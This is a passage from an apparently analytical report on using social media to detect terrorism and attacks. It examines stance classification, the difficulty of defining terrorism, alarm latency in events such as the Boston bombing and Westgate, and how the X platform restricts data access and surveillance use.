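Some researchers have tried to measure stance instead of sentiment. Magdy, Darwish and Weber (2015), in *#FailedRevolutions*, found that Arabic tweets supporting Islamic State (ISIS) tended to use the group's full name, while those opposing it tended to use its Arabic acronym, Daesh. A native speaker judged a sample of 1,000 tweets for each form. Of the tweets with the full name, 93.1% supported the group. Of those with the acronym, 77.3% opposed it, 7.5% supported it and the rest were neutral or spam. Neither name expresses a mood, so a sentiment classifier would miss this evidence.

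The researchers then labelled users by the name they preferred for the group, including only people who had mentioned it at least ten times and had used the same form in at least 70% of those tweets. This gave 11,332 supporters and 45,628 opponents. The native speaker checked 100 of them and found every label correct.

Magdy and colleagues then took about 7,000 supporters and the same number of opponents, and kept only what each had tweeted before first taking a side. They trained a support vector machine to predict from these older tweets which side each person would later take. It was right 87% of the time, which is the study's best-known figure.

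That is an impressive result for a narrow question. Everyone in the test later took a clear position on ISIS, and the program had no category for the many people who never mention it. The test also used equal numbers of supporters and opponents, whereas the study had found four opponents for every supporter. The program misclassified 9.7% of the opponents as future supporters. At four to one, nearly a third of the people it labelled as future supporters would be opponents.

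The clues the program relied on are another problem with using such a program for policing. Of the 50 hashtags that pointed most strongly to later support for ISIS, most were political, concerning the Arab Spring uprisings, Egypt's ousted president Mohamed Morsi, and protest movements in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. Only three were about religion. Magdy and colleagues concluded that much of the support grew out of frustration with failed revolutions. However, a great many people shared that frustration without ever backing ISIS.

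Some opponents of ISIS supported the al-Nusra Front, a rival armed group in Syria. The label "against ISIS" was correct for them, but reading it as "against political violence" would be a serious mistake.

### What a total can show that a single tweet cannot

Ceron, Curini and Iacus (2018), in *ISIS at its apogee*, studied 26.2 million Arabic tweets about ISIS from July 2014 to January 2015. They reported that, of the tweets that were either positive or negative, an average of 25.1% were positive. Their "sentiment" measures stance, because three Arabic-speaking students labelled the 1,600 training tweets by their attitude to ISIS. One tweet they labelled positive accuses the group's enemies of attacking it out of hatred for God's law, and a word list would score that tweet as negative. One of the hostile tweets uses the full name "Islamic State", so the rule that treats the full name as a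 sign of support would have misclassified it.

The program that processed the other tweets estimates the share of each class directly, without deciding which tweets belong to it. A simplified example with invented figures shows how this is possible. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in 60% of supportive tweets and 10% of hostile ones, according to the hand-labelled sample, and in 20% of all the tweets collected. If s is the supportive share, then

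0.6 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.2

and s is 0.2, so a fifth of the tweets are supportive. Yet a tweet containing the phrase has only a 60% chance of being one of them (0.6 × 0.2 / 0.2). The total can be accurate while every individual verdict remains doubtful. The method does assume that supporters and opponents use the phrase as often in the whole collection as in the labelled sample.

Ceron and colleagues found that the daily share of supportive tweets fell when ISIS attacked mosques or imams, and also when it won major battles. The share also fell when more people joined the discussion, to 12.9% on days with over 200,000 tweets, about half the overall average of 25.1%. Quiet days probably overrepresent committed supporters, so the 25.1% is not a reliable estimate of the proportion of Arabic speakers, or even of Arabic Twitter users, who supported ISIS.

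The researchers also compared 61 countries and found that those where tweets were more favourable to ISIS sent fewer people to fight for it. A rise in the favourable share from 10% to 20% was associated with a drop of more than half in the expected number of fighters. Ceron and colleagues suggest that sympathisers who feel isolated at home are more likely to leave. The location data are unreliable, since the researchers could locate only 45% of the tweets and some supporters falsely gave American addresses, but the pattern held when they left out the United States.

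They also warn of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds for the individuals in them. Their figures do not imply that a person who tweets against ISIS is more likely to join it. A government could use the figures to decide where to spend money on prevention, but a police officer could learn nothing from them about the author of a particular tweet.

### Who decides what counts as terrorism

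Measuring stance requires a named target, and "terrorism" is a much vaguer one than ISIS. Philosophers of science discuss this kind of problem under the heading of construct validity. A construct is something that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe, as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. A measurement has construct validity if it reliably follows the construct that the researchers had in mind. Applied to counter-terrorism software, the argument has these steps:

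1. A program that looks for terrorists or terrorist content needs a definition of terrorism, either in its instructions or in the labels on its training examples.
2. Governments and scholars have not agreed on a definition.
3. More data cannot settle the disagreement, because to call an act terrorism is partly to judge whether it was legitimate.
4. The labels therefore carry the values and politics of whoever does the labelling.
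5. The program learns these values and applies them to everyone it examines.

Definitions of terrorism differ widely. When the terrorism scholar Alex Schmid reviewed more than 100 of them, he found that they shared at most one element, violence. The Global Terrorism Database, which many researchers use, counts only acts by non-state actors. A 2014 Saudi law classed calling for atheist thought as terrorism, even without violence. Even agencies within one country use different definitions. A classifier trained on Saudi labels and one trained on the database's labels could both score 99% on their own tests and flag entirely different people.

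The third step is more open to question. People also disagree about what counts as spam, but spam filters work well enough because most messages are clear cases. Similarly, few people outside jihadist circles would deny that Osama bin Laden was a terrorist. The argument therefore does not show that every label is arbitrary. It is strongest for disputed cases, which in politics tend to involve a government's opponents. Mistakes also do more harm here, since a visit from the police is much worse than a wrongly filtered e-mail.

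A better approach is to look for something narrower than terrorism in general, with a definition that leaves very little room for the labeller's politics. For example, labellers can identify claims of responsibility by checking whether a post states that a particular group carried out a particular attack. Al-Shabaab's admirers and enemies should give the same answer. They could also agree on whether a writer reports hearing gunfire at the time of posting.

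Narrow questions, such as whether a post claims responsibility for an attack, miss the many attackers who announce nothing, and such claims can be false. Someone must also choose which groups to watch. That choice is political, although a published list of groups is easier to challenge in court than thousands of labels in a training set. Narrow questions can also be vague. Graders in Riabi and colleagues' study disagreed widely about how strongly posts called for action, so asking what a post states is safer than asking how extreme it is.

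### What language models repair

A language model processes a whole sentence, which should help with several rows of the table, but quotation was still a weakness in 2024. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could distinguish using words from mentioning them, as when somebody repeats a hateful remark to refute it. Even recent models failed, so they classed replies to hate speech and misinformation as hate speech and misinformation themselves. Instructions that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

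The models that Zhang and colleagues tested also confused the rule about harmful intention with the one about practical instructions for doing harm. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" breaks only the first rule, because it contains no instructions, but Llama 3.1 flagged it under both. In a collection of real conversations with chatbots, when the two rules called for different answers, GPT-5.2 got both right only 17% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 7%. The models seem to have relied instead on a general impression of harm. This matters for monitoring because anger, threat and incitement are easy to confuse in the same way.

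Newer models may well do better, but some of the difficulty is that people also disagree about which texts show harmful intention. When five people with research backgrounds in language processing labelled 200 deliberately difficult texts, pairs of them agreed about harmful intention only 71% of the time on average.

A model that understands language better also cannot supply facts missing from the post. A current model would probably classify Chambers's tweet as a joke from its tone, but to reach the High Court's level of confidence it would need information about his flight and followers, which the monitor would have to collect. *SICI* (2026), a paper on how language models detect stance, advises against inferring personal beliefs from indirect text or sparse text, such as most tweets, and recommends human review in sensitive settings.

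Language models do not solve the problem of definition, but they allow the political judgements to be written in a paragraph of instructions instead of spread over the thousands of labels used to train a classifier. Outsiders can read and criticise those instructions if the agency publishes them.

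## How early posts can reveal an attack

The first public post about an attack may appear within a minute, but it does the police no good until someone has found it, believed it and sent officers out. Several things have to happen in order:

1. Somebody near the event posts about it.
2. The monitor's program collects the post.
3. A classifier sorts it.
4. Enough such posts arrive to set off an alarm.
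5. An officer checks the alarm.
6. The police act.

The system's latency, the time between the event and the moment someone can act on the signal, is the sum of the first five delays. A faster classifier shortens only the third. Ngoge's prototype already scores a tweet in far less than a second, so making it a hundred times faster would not bring help noticeably sooner.

The longest delays tend to come after the first post. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines plane crashed at San Francisco airport. *Finding the signal in the noise* (Callcut, Moore and colleagues, 2017) reports that the first tweet appeared 30 seconds after the crash, before any emergency call. Tweets about the crash took 18 minutes to reach 200 a minute, the rate at which the researchers proposed putting hospitals on standby. People can take longer still to respond, and police arrested Paul Chambers a week after his tweet.

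### Counting posts per minute

The simplest alarm counts posts containing a chosen word, such as "explosion", and goes off when the number in one minute is well above the usual level. Crime analysts use the same method, called threshold analysis, but run it once a month instead of every minute. The alarm doesn't judge individual posts or measure sentiment.

Suppose the word normally appears in 20 posts a minute. If people posted independently of each other at a steady rate, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k posts in a minute is

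P(k) = 20^k × e^(−20) / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, in this case about 4.5, so an alarm set at 34 posts is about three standard deviations above the average. Adding up P(34), P(35) and so on gives 0.0027, so chance alone sets off the alarm in 0.27% of minutes. Over the 1,440 minutes in a day, one word would produce about four false alarms. Ten words with the same average would produce about forty.

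Raising the alarm threshold to 40 posts would cut false alarms to about one every thirteen days per word. But a real attack would then have to generate more posts before the alarm went off, and a small one may never generate enough.

Four false alarms a day is also optimistic, because people copy and answer each other, which makes real counts vary more than they would if people posted independently. Of the 3.8 million tweets that Callcut and colleagues collected about five American emergencies, 55% were retweets. If the standard deviation were 8 instead of 4.5, an alarm set at 34 would go off by mistake roughly sixty times a day.

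Some of the swings have nothing to do with events. Petrović (2012), in the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Real-time Event Detection in Massive Streams*, shows that the hashtag #ww, which animal lovers use for "woof Wednesday", peaks every week. A program can allow for this by comparing each Wednesday with earlier Wednesdays, but only after it has data from a few of them.

Counting words also misses events. When a ferry sank off Zanzibar in 2011, neither "ferry" nor "Zanzibar" became noticeably more frequent in Petrović's collection of 51 million tweets. With a burst threshold that other researchers had used, 44% of the events he tested went undetected.

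### Looking for the first story

Petrović worked with Miles Osborne and Victor Lavrenko on first-story detection, a method that looks for novelty instead of volume. The program compares each new tweet with earlier ones and measures how much it differs from the most similar one. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the tweet may be the first report of an event.

In a simplified version, the similarity of two tweets is the number of words they share, divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. The distance is 1 minus the similarity. If a new tweet is "loud explosion near the station" and the closest earlier tweet is "queue near the ticket office", they share two words out of five, so the similarity is 2 / √(5 × 5) = 0.4 and the distance is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.4, the distance exceeds it and the new tweet counts as new. If somebody then writes "explosion at the station,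 loud", that tweet shares four words with the first report. The distance is only 0.2, so the program adds it to the same cluster instead of starting another.

Comparing each new tweet with all earlier ones would take longer as the stream grew. Petrović's program avoids this with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts tweets into buckets so that similar tweets will probably land in the same one. It looks for near matches in the new tweet's buckets and discards old tweets as it goes, so the work per tweet stays constant.

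Novelty alone is a very poor guide to news, because people constantly say things that nobody has said before. Over 99% of the "events" the program found were not events. One was someone wondering how much weight they would gain from living behind a fast-food restaurant.

Petrović therefore made the program wait up to ten minutes and report a new tweet only if at least one similar tweet followed. He had chosen 27 real events in advance without looking at the tweets. Reporting tweets on novelty alone caught 25 of them, and waiting for a second tweet caught 23 with significantly better precision. The precision was still low, so he tried reporting an event only if people were also looking up a related page on Wikipedia. At one setting, this caught 7 of the 27 events with 13% precision. Using page views from an hour later caught 8 events and raised the precision to 28%, but he rejected that version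 because an hour is too long for real-time detection.

Another way to remove the rubbish is to add a classifier, which *A Tutorial on Event Detection using Social Media Data Analysis* (Karimiziarani, 2022) calls the hybrid approach. *Facebook, Twitter and Google Plus for Breaking News* (Osborne and Dredze, 2014) applied it to 97 million tweets from three weeks in December 2013. First-story detection, with the rule that a second tweet must follow, returned 3.3 million possible events. A classifier trained on about 100,000 labelled examples reduced these to 6,053, or about 275 a day, which is a workable number for a newsroom. The classifier separated newsworthy items from trivial ones but did not measure sentiment.

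### Boston and four other American emergencies

At 2:49 p.m. on 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. Cassa, Chunara and colleagues (2013), in *Twitter as a Sentinel in Emergency Situations*, examined tweets that carried coordinates within 35 miles of the finish. Words beginning with "explos" or "explod" appeared three minutes after the blasts. Only one tweet in the area had used such a word the day before, so even a handful stood out. The state's health alert network notified hospitals at 2:59, and tweets from CNN, the Associated Press and a local television station came shortly after. The Boston Globe was faster, tweeting a witness's account of two loud booms by 2:57, according to Twitter's *The Boston bombing*.

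The public was seven minutes ahead of the hospital alert. But Callcut and colleagues found that, for the same attack, their alarm would have gone off two and a half minutes after the official notice.

Cassa and colleagues timed the first tweets, whereas Callcut and colleagues timed the moment when tweets reached 200 a minute, which took seven minutes. The two studies probably also compared the tweets with different official messages. Cassa and colleagues mention that a medical dispatch centre was already radioing hospitals before the electronic alert went out, and a radio call at around four and a half minutes would account for the gap. The evidence from the bombing therefore supports a lead of several minutes or none, depending on whether one times the first tweets or the later surge, and which official message one compares them with.

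Callcut and colleagues set their alarm against official records for five emergencies:

| Event | Time to reach 200 tweets a minute | Compared with the official notice |
|---|---|---|
| Napa earthquake, 2014 | 2 minutes | Earlier |
| Boston bombing, 2013 | 7 minutes | 2.5 minutes later |
| San Francisco plane crash, 2013 | 18 minutes | Earlier |
| Marysville school shooting, 2014 | About half an hour | Within 2 minutes of it |
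| Sandy Hook school shooting, 2012 | Barely reached in the first hour | No clear time on record |

Alarms were slowest for the shootings, which resemble a typical terrorist attack more than an earthquake does. Few people inside Sandy Hook, an elementary school, could have posted anything, and the median over the first hour was ten tweets a minute. By contrast, an earthquake shakes thousands of people with phones at once. Karimiziarani notes that tweets about the 2011 Virginia earthquake crossed the United States faster than the shaking did. The method works best in crowded, well-connected places, but the police and the press are already at big public events like the marathon. A raid on a remote village would be more like Sandy Hook, with few early posts.

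The researchers also chose their search terms after the events, pairing "Boston" with "explosion" and "plane" with "Asiana", which nobody could have known to search for beforehand. To test general words, they ran a search around the 2016 Super Bowl, combining terms such as "shooting" and "attack" with place names around San Francisco. They report that a threshold of 200 tweets a minute would not have set off a false alarm, either during the game or after someone stabbed a highway patrol officer in the city that week. However, they also report 72,952 matching tweets in the two hours around the stabbing, which is about 600 a minute, or three times the threshold. They may have applied a further filter by location, but they do not explain the discrepancy, so the test is weak evidence that the system would avoid false alarms.

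### Are emergency calls just as fast?

Early posts may not give earlier warning of an attack, because people who hear gunfire call the police. Callcut and colleagues write that tweets came before the first 911 calls in every event except Sandy Hook. They have a specific time for the plane crash, but their own data cannot support the claim for the Marysville shooting, because they used the time of the first 911 call as the start of the event and discarded every earlier tweet.

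Even when a tweet comes before an emergency call, comparing their times overstates the tweet's advantage. In one conversation, a dispatcher can ask where the gunman is, judge whether the caller sounds genuine and send a car. A tweet must still be collected and sorted, trigger an alarm and be checked. In San Francisco, the tweet had a 30-second head start, but the alarm would have taken 18 minutes.

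Posts could still add to what callers report. Dozens of witnesses around a building can describe different entrances at once, even when the phone lines are jammed. Posts may also matter more in countries where people distrust the police or cannot reach them by phone. Ngoge's complaint that many Kenyans do not report crimes gives this some support. None of the American studies tested either possibility.

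### Twitter and the newswires

Researchers have more often compared Twitter with news agencies, whose reports carry reliable timestamps. In his thesis, Petrović looked for the first mention of 27 events on Twitter and in agency reports. Twitter was first on 21 and the agencies on four, and the other two never appeared in the agency reports. Twitter led by 18 minutes on the car bomb in Oslo in July 2011, by 40 on the shooting at a Norwegian youth camp later that day, and by 28 on a bombing in Delhi that September.

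A year later the result had changed. Petrović, Osborne and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Can Twitter Replace Newswire for Breaking News?* that neither source consistently led on major news. Hollander reports in *Twitter not quicker than newswires on breaking news say researchers* that the agencies were first on 15 events and Twitter on eight, still including Oslo, while four were tied. The old and new counts both cover 27 events from 2011 and 51 million tweets, so the researchers probably found earlier agency reports the second time.

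Osborne and Dredze repeated the comparison for major events of December 2013 and found the agencies further ahead. The agencies had 22 first reports and Twitter had nine, with ties counting for both. The only terrorist attack on the list, a car bomb in Mali, appeared on Twitter and in agency reports in the same minute. The news took more than four hours to reach Google Plus and nine and a half to reach Facebook. When part of the ceiling fell in front of an audience at the Apollo Theatre in London, the agencies reported it a minute before Twitter.

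However, in a doctoral thesis at Adelaide, Matthews (2019) tested whether social media activity helps predict later news activity and found that social media reacted faster. Both results can be right, because how quickly discussion of a subject grows is separate from who mentions it first.

All these figures are upper limits on the lead a police force would get. The researchers knew what had happened and searched backwards for the earliest mention. A live system has to recognise that tweet among millions, and Petrović's needed up to ten minutes to do so even moderately well. A ten-minute wait would reduce the 18-minute lead in Oslo to about eight. Police also learn of bombings from patrols and callers rather than from Reuters, which could shorten the lead further.

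### Westgate

Gunmen entered the Westgate mall in Nairobi around noon on 21 September 2013, beginning a four-day siege that killed 67 people. Card, MacKinnon and Meier, in *#Westgate Tweets*, put the number of tweets at over 730,000. Ishengoma (2014), in *Online Social Networks and Terrorism 2.0 in Developing Countries*, found that tweets with the hashtag #Westgate were most frequent in the first hours and that 65% were original posts.

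Collecting the tweets was harder. In *Twitter in the Cross Fire*, Simon, Goldberg and colleagues (2014) used their own software to follow the siege and gathered 67,849 tweets. They started at 13:39, more than an hour and a half after the attack began, stopped at night, and added new hashtags by hand as people invented them. Users complained at the time about the number of hashtags. A monitor who searches by hashtag must first learn which ones people are using, and new ones keep appearing during an attack.

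Al-Shabaab, the group behind the attack, tweeted under the same hashtag as the public. Simon and colleagues counted 258 tweets from its accounts. Mair (2017), in *#Westgate*, analysed 556 and concluded that the group mainly wanted to control the story of the attack and keep its audience. Al-Shabaab tweeted under its own initials, so finding these tweets required no sentiment analysis. Twitter repeatedly suspended its accounts, and the group opened new ones under slightly different names, which an officer could find with an ordinary search.

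Simon and colleagues tried sentiment analysis on tweets from Kenyan officials and emergency services. The commercial program they used agreed with human labels on 61% of a test sample. Agreement rose to 86% when tweets the program classified as neutral were left out, but the program still missed a third of the negative tweets. The two people who labelled the sample agreed with each other on only 61.5% of it.

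Coordination seems to have been the slow part of the official response. The Kenya Police had opened its Twitter account nine days before the attack. So many ministries, commanders and agencies were tweeting at once that the public struggled to follow them, and their social media managers agreed on a common hashtag only on 24 September, the last day of the siege. Some false information stood for two days before anyone corrected it, and an earlier alarm would not have helped with any of these problems.

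Live posts can also help the attackers. Simon and colleagues found that tweets during the siege gave away sensitive information. Ishengoma cites a study in which Oh, Agrawal and Rao argued that information on social networks helped the gunmen in the 2008 Mumbai attacks make decisions. This risk is a good reason not to ask witnesses to tweet what they see, because witnesses who phone reach only the police. It isn't really an argument against monitoring, since people will post during an attack whether or not the police are watching.

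### Rumours

A false report can produce the same burst of posts as a true one. In April 2013, a bogus tweet from the Associated Press's account reported an attack on the White House. Cassa and colleagues recount that users passed it on over 4,000 times and that automated trading systems reacted to it before the market recovered. An alarm that counts posts about explosions would also have gone off. The trading systems' reaction shows the risk of letting a machine act on such posts without a human check.

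A monitoring program should count witnesses instead of posts, because a thousand copies of one message are one piece of evidence, while ten people near the same street describing a bang in their own words are probably ten. The program can easily remove retweets, but establishing who is near the street is harder, because only 2.9% of the tweets in Osborne and Dredze's sample carried a location. The Boston Marathon bombing still produced a clear signal, but the crowd there was dense and there had been almost no earlier tweets about explosions.

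How much a rumour matters depends on what the police do with it. According to Callcut and colleagues, the vast majority of early information about the San Francisco crash was wrong, but there had been a crash, and hospitals were right to prepare. Two of the Boston tweets blamed Koreans for the bombs. An ambulance crew could ignore that detail, but detectives looking for suspects could do harm by acting on it.

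Once an attack is public knowledge, tracking rumours means following the public's reaction. *Tweeting the terror* (2014), a study of the Woolwich murder, modelled how large a flow of retweets would grow and how long it would last. A police press officer could use such a model to decide which false story to answer first, but it cannot detect an attack because the flows it describes start when people are already discussing one.

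### Forecasting a protest and forecasting an attack

An alarm raised during an attack can at best bring help sooner. Preventing an attack requires forecasting it, and most successful forecasts from social media have been of protests.

In *On the early detection of threats in the real world*, Bouma, Rajadell and colleagues (2012) tested a forecasting system at TNO, a Dutch research institute, on tweets about clashes between Turks and Kurds in Amsterdam in October 2011. For each minute, the system scored the tweets for sentiment, threats, talk of demonstrations and whether they referred to the past, present or future. It treated the first 24 hours as normal, then looked for later minutes that differed from normal by more than any minute in that period. It raised an alarm only if threats, negative sentiment and talk of demonstrations were all rising and the tweets were not about the past.

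Early on the Friday, the system flagged a future threat, hours before a demonstration that afternoon. It flagged others before the worst violence on Sunday. It raised no alarm during a peaceful four-day walking event in Nijmegen. These results are encouraging, but Bouma and colleagues tested only these two events and already knew how both had turned out. The tweets behind Friday's warning were also open calls to demonstrate, so anyone reading them would have drawn the same conclusion.

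EMBERS, a much larger American system led from Virginia Tech, made its forecasts before the events. From November 2012 it used tweets, news, blogs and economic data to warn of civil unrest in ten Latin American countries. An outside organisation, MITRE, scored the warnings against the protests that later took place. On average, the warnings came about a week before the events. One of the system's programs searched for protest announcements that mentioned a future date.

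Protest organisers need a crowd, so they have to announce where and when to meet. Protests are also common enough for a program to learn from hundreds of examples. Someone planning a bombing gains nothing by announcing the place and time, and needs at most a few accomplices, whom he can message in private. Such attacks are also rare and differ from each other, so a program has less to learn from.

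Less direct signs have the same limitation. Nature Asia summarises work by Javier Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues, who found that exchanges on Twitter sped up before events with internal momentum, such as some protests, even while the number of tweets was still low. Borge-Holthoefer cautioned that a forecaster would have to know beforehand which conversations to examine. Events with an outside trigger did not show this pattern, and a surprise attack is such an event for the people who tweet about it.

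Some attackers do announce themselves. On 1 January 2025, Shamsud-Din Jabbar drove a pickup truck into a New Year crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The FBI said that he had posted five videos to Facebook between 1:29 and 3:02 that morning, declaring his support for Islamic State. The attack began at about 3:15. The judges in the Chambers case had thought a real bomber unlikely to announce himself in roughly this way.

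Jabbar posted the first video an hour and three-quarters before the attack, which is a long warning compared with the other alarms described here. But five videos from one man are too few to count as a burst of posts, and a program that reads text would have needed a transcript to classify them. Even if a monitor could have seen the videos and a program had flagged the first one immediately, an officer would still have had to take it seriously, identify Jabbar and find one truck in a city full of people celebrating. He posted the last video 13 minutes before the attack.

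## What real-time access and daily scanning require

A classifier can sort only the posts it receives, and each platform decides which posts to release, to whom and at what price. Ngoge collected his tweets through a free connection in 2016. Twitter ended free access in 2023, the year it became X. X now charges for each post and bans most of what police would want to do with the data.

### Five kinds of access

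Programs usually obtain posts through an API (application programming interface), a connection that a platform provides for outside software. A monitor has five main options for obtaining posts.

| Type of access | What the monitor receives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Posts that contain chosen words, or come from chosen users or places | Relevant posts in other words, and sometimes part of the matching posts |
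| Random sample | 1% or 10% of all public posts | The other 99% or 90% |
| Full stream | Every public post on one platform | Private messages and all other platforms |
| Purchased feed | Posts collected by a vendor, often from several platforms | Whatever the vendor lacks, which the buyer may be unable to check |
| Scraping | Whatever a program can copy from web pages | Anything the platform hides, and everything once it blocks the program |

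How much the gaps matter depends on the task. A random sample is good enough for following public reaction, but it can miss the first witnesses to an attack. If ten witnesses tweet in the first three minutes, a 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^10), and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). An alarm set at 200 posts a minute in the full stream would have to be set at two a minute in the 1% sample, and a few chance posts could trigger it.

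Scraping avoids X's fees, but X tells developers to use only its official API. A police force that relied on scraping could lose access to the data whenever X changed its pages or blocked the scraper.

### The Kenyan prototype's 30-second limit

According to Ngoge, Twitter disconnected each request for data after 30 seconds. He lists this as a limitation of the study because it reduced the number of tweets he could collect. But he designed the program to send a new request every 30 seconds, and if it had done so all week, it would have missed very little.

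The thesis's examples suggest that the limit was not the main problem. Four sample tweets, posted within 42 seconds on 8 March 2016, are numbered 12100, 12112, 12119 and 12182. If the program numbered tweets as they arrived, it was receiving about two a second, which would come to more than a million in seven days. Ngoge kept 346, so he must have connected only briefly or discarded nearly everything. In either case, the prototype was not monitoring Twitter continuously. A program that connects for 30 seconds a day has a 1 in 2,880 chance of being connected when an attack begins.

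Live connections used to work in half-minute pieces, but X's *Consuming streaming data* now describes a single request that stays open indefinitely, like the download of an endless file. X sends a signal at least every 20 seconds to show that the connection is still working. It says 99% of posts arrive within six to seven seconds, though for the full stream and the random samples it promises only that 99% will arrive within a minute. Both delays are short compared with the minutes it takes for enough posts to set off an alarm.

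Surges are harder to handle, and X advises developers to prepare for five to ten times the normal volume. If a program reads too slowly, X drops the connection and discards the posts waiting to be read. A monitor should expect a surge during an attack, so a system that has worked for months on quiet days could fail then.

### What Twitter's filtered stream left out

In the early 2010s Twitter let anyone receive tweets that matched chosen keywords, places or users for free, up to 1% of all tweets at that moment. Above that limit it sent only some of the matches and did not explain how it chose them. *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared this free stream with the full stream, which was very expensive.

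Researchers sent the same query for tweets about Syria to Twitter's full stream and its free stream for 28 days, from 14 December 2011 to 10 January 2012. The query used hashtags such as #homs and #damascus, one activist account and a geographic box around the country. The full stream returned 1,280,344 tweets and the free stream 528,592. On an average day the free stream had 43.5% of the tweets, but its share dropped when tweets about Syria surged. Anyone monitoring the free stream would therefore have missed the largest share of tweets on the busiest days.

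The 1% limit does not seem to explain the loss. Twitter carried about 400 million tweets a day in 2013, so 1% would be 4 million, and the Syria query matched only about 46,000 a day. Twitter was smaller in late 2011, but surely not almost ninety times smaller. Morstatter and colleagues suggest that people tweeting less during Western holidays may have lowered the limit, but that could account for only a small part of the gap. Someone who trusted the documentation would have assumed that the data was complete.

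The missing tweets were not a random selection either. Morstatter and colleagues ranked the most common hashtags in each stream and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, a measure that checks every pair of hashtags to see whether both lists put them in the same order. Leaving ties aside,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten hashtags make 45 pairs. If 36 pairs are in the same order in both lists and 9 are not, tau is (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6. Tau ranges from 1 for identical lists to −1 for reversed ones. Random samples of the full stream, the same size as the free stream, reproduced the top ten hashtags well. The free stream did much worse, with negative scores on some days, but it did better on lists of several hundred hashtags.

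The stream also missed many of the central users in the discussion. On an average day, it identified 4.2 of the ten users whom the most people retweeted, and the daily count ranged from zero to nine. Ngoge hoped to use data from this kind of stream to expose terrorist networks and their structure, but a network drawn from one day's tweets would probably have left out most of its central accounts.

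A follow-up, *When is it Biased?* (2014), found that Twitter's separate 1% sample of all tweets was random. But searching it returns fewer tweets than the filtered stream does. If a query matches 10% of all tweets, the random sample returns 0.1% of all tweets, whereas the filtered stream returns up to 1% but is sometimes biased. The paper suggests using the random sample to spot periods when the filtered stream is misleading, which was affordable in 2014 because both were free.

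### Few posts carry a location

Ngoge's map needs coordinates for every tweet, but only 1.45% of the tweets in Morstatter and colleagues' full stream had a location attached. X's *Advanced filtering with geo data* gives a similar figure of 1% to 2%. About four-fifths of these geotagged tweets have only a "place", most often a whole city. About 30% to 40% of tweets are from users with a location in their profile, but users can type anything there, even a fictional location, and X does not verify it.

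The number of tweets found falls quickly as the search area gets smaller. A search in X's tutorial finds about 734,000 tweets about the Tokyo Olympics from March to June 2021. Only about 5,500 have a location in the United States attached, and about 50 have one in San Francisco. Searching by profile finds about 1,650 tweets from accounts that name San Francisco, but those people may have been elsewhere when they tweeted.

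Precise locations have also become rarer. In June 2019 Twitter removed the option to attach exact coordinates in its phone apps, except through the built-in camera. Other companies' programs could still attach them then, but under X's *Geo guidelines* a post created through the API can now carry only a place, not exact coordinates. The Boston Marathon study relied on tweets with coordinates, so a researcher who repeated it today would have far fewer tweets to analyze.

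One of Ngoge's sample tweets is a retweet with coordinates in Kisumu, in western Kenya. According to X, a retweet cannot have a location attached. Unless the sender typed the "RT" by hand, the coordinates must have another source, most likely the sender's profile. The map marker would then show where the account's owner had said they lived.

A monitor can instead look for place names in the text, such as "Westgate" in "explosion at Westgate". This finds more tweets, but it also includes tweets from people on other continents discussing the news.

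### Who controls access

Geofeedia was an American company that sold police a tool for searching social media by place and topic. *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product* (Cagle, 2016) describes how the company got its data, which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California learned by requesting public records from 63 law enforcement agencies. Instagram supplied a stream of public posts, including any attached locations. Facebook supplied ranked posts on chosen topics through a feed meant for media companies and brands. Twitter supplied a searchable database of public tweets through a subsidiary.

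Geofeedia claimed over 500 law enforcement and public safety clients and advertised its coverage of the protests in Ferguson, Missouri. Police in Oakland and Baltimore used it to monitor protests. In 2016 the company promoted "sentiment" analytics and alerts triggered by emoji.

Instagram and Facebook cut Geofeedia off on 19 September 2016, after the ACLU had reported its findings to them. Facebook said the firm had violated its terms, according to *Firm linked to social media surveillance loses data access* (2016). Twitter suspended it on 11 October, the day the ACLU published. Twitter had long banned using its data for surveillance and had added stricter terms to Geofeedia's contract that February, but in July Geofeedia was still advertising its product for monitoring protests. Twitter enforced the rule only after outsiders had filed public records requests. Later that year Twitter's Chris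 Moody repeated that developers must not let law enforcement use the data for surveillance and, as Silicon UK reported, added that this applied even though the posts were public.

Twitter next restricted access by charging for it. In February 2023 it announced that free access would end on the 9th, according to Gizmodo (2023), and then moved the date to the 13th. Qualified academics also lost their free allowance of 10 million tweets a month, according to Computing's *Twitter confirms*. By March, researchers were alarmed by a price of $42,000 a month. Stokel-Walker (2023), in *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone*, counted more than 17,500 academic papers based on Twitter data since 2020.

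By April 2026 X had replaced its monthly plans of $200 and $5,000 with payment by use, as Duong (2026) reported in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan*. The company now charges half a cent for each post a program reads and one cent for each user profile, according to its published price list. At that price Ngoge's 346 tweets would cost $1.73. In late November 2026 X limited pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month, up from 2 million in the summer according to Xpoz (2026), which sells a competing service.

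Larger customers must apply for an Enterprise contract at a negotiated price. According to X's *Enterprise API*, only these customers can get the full stream and the 1% and 10% random samples. The sample that could reveal bias in the filtered stream is therefore no longer free, and few outsiders could now repeat Morstatter and colleagues' comparison.

### X's rules on surveillance

X's *Restricted use cases* prohibits the use of its data "by any entity for surveillance purposes", but its contract forbids surveillance and intelligence gathering "unless explicitly approved by X in writing". Anyone who passes posts to a government body must have an Enterprise contract and tell X who each government customer is. Nobody may pass them to a body whose primary mission includes surveillance or intelligence gathering. The agreement published in October 2025 contained the same clauses (X, 2025).

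This last ban clearly covers intelligence services. It may not cover ordinary police forces, but they would still need X's approval for most of the monitoring that advocates propose.

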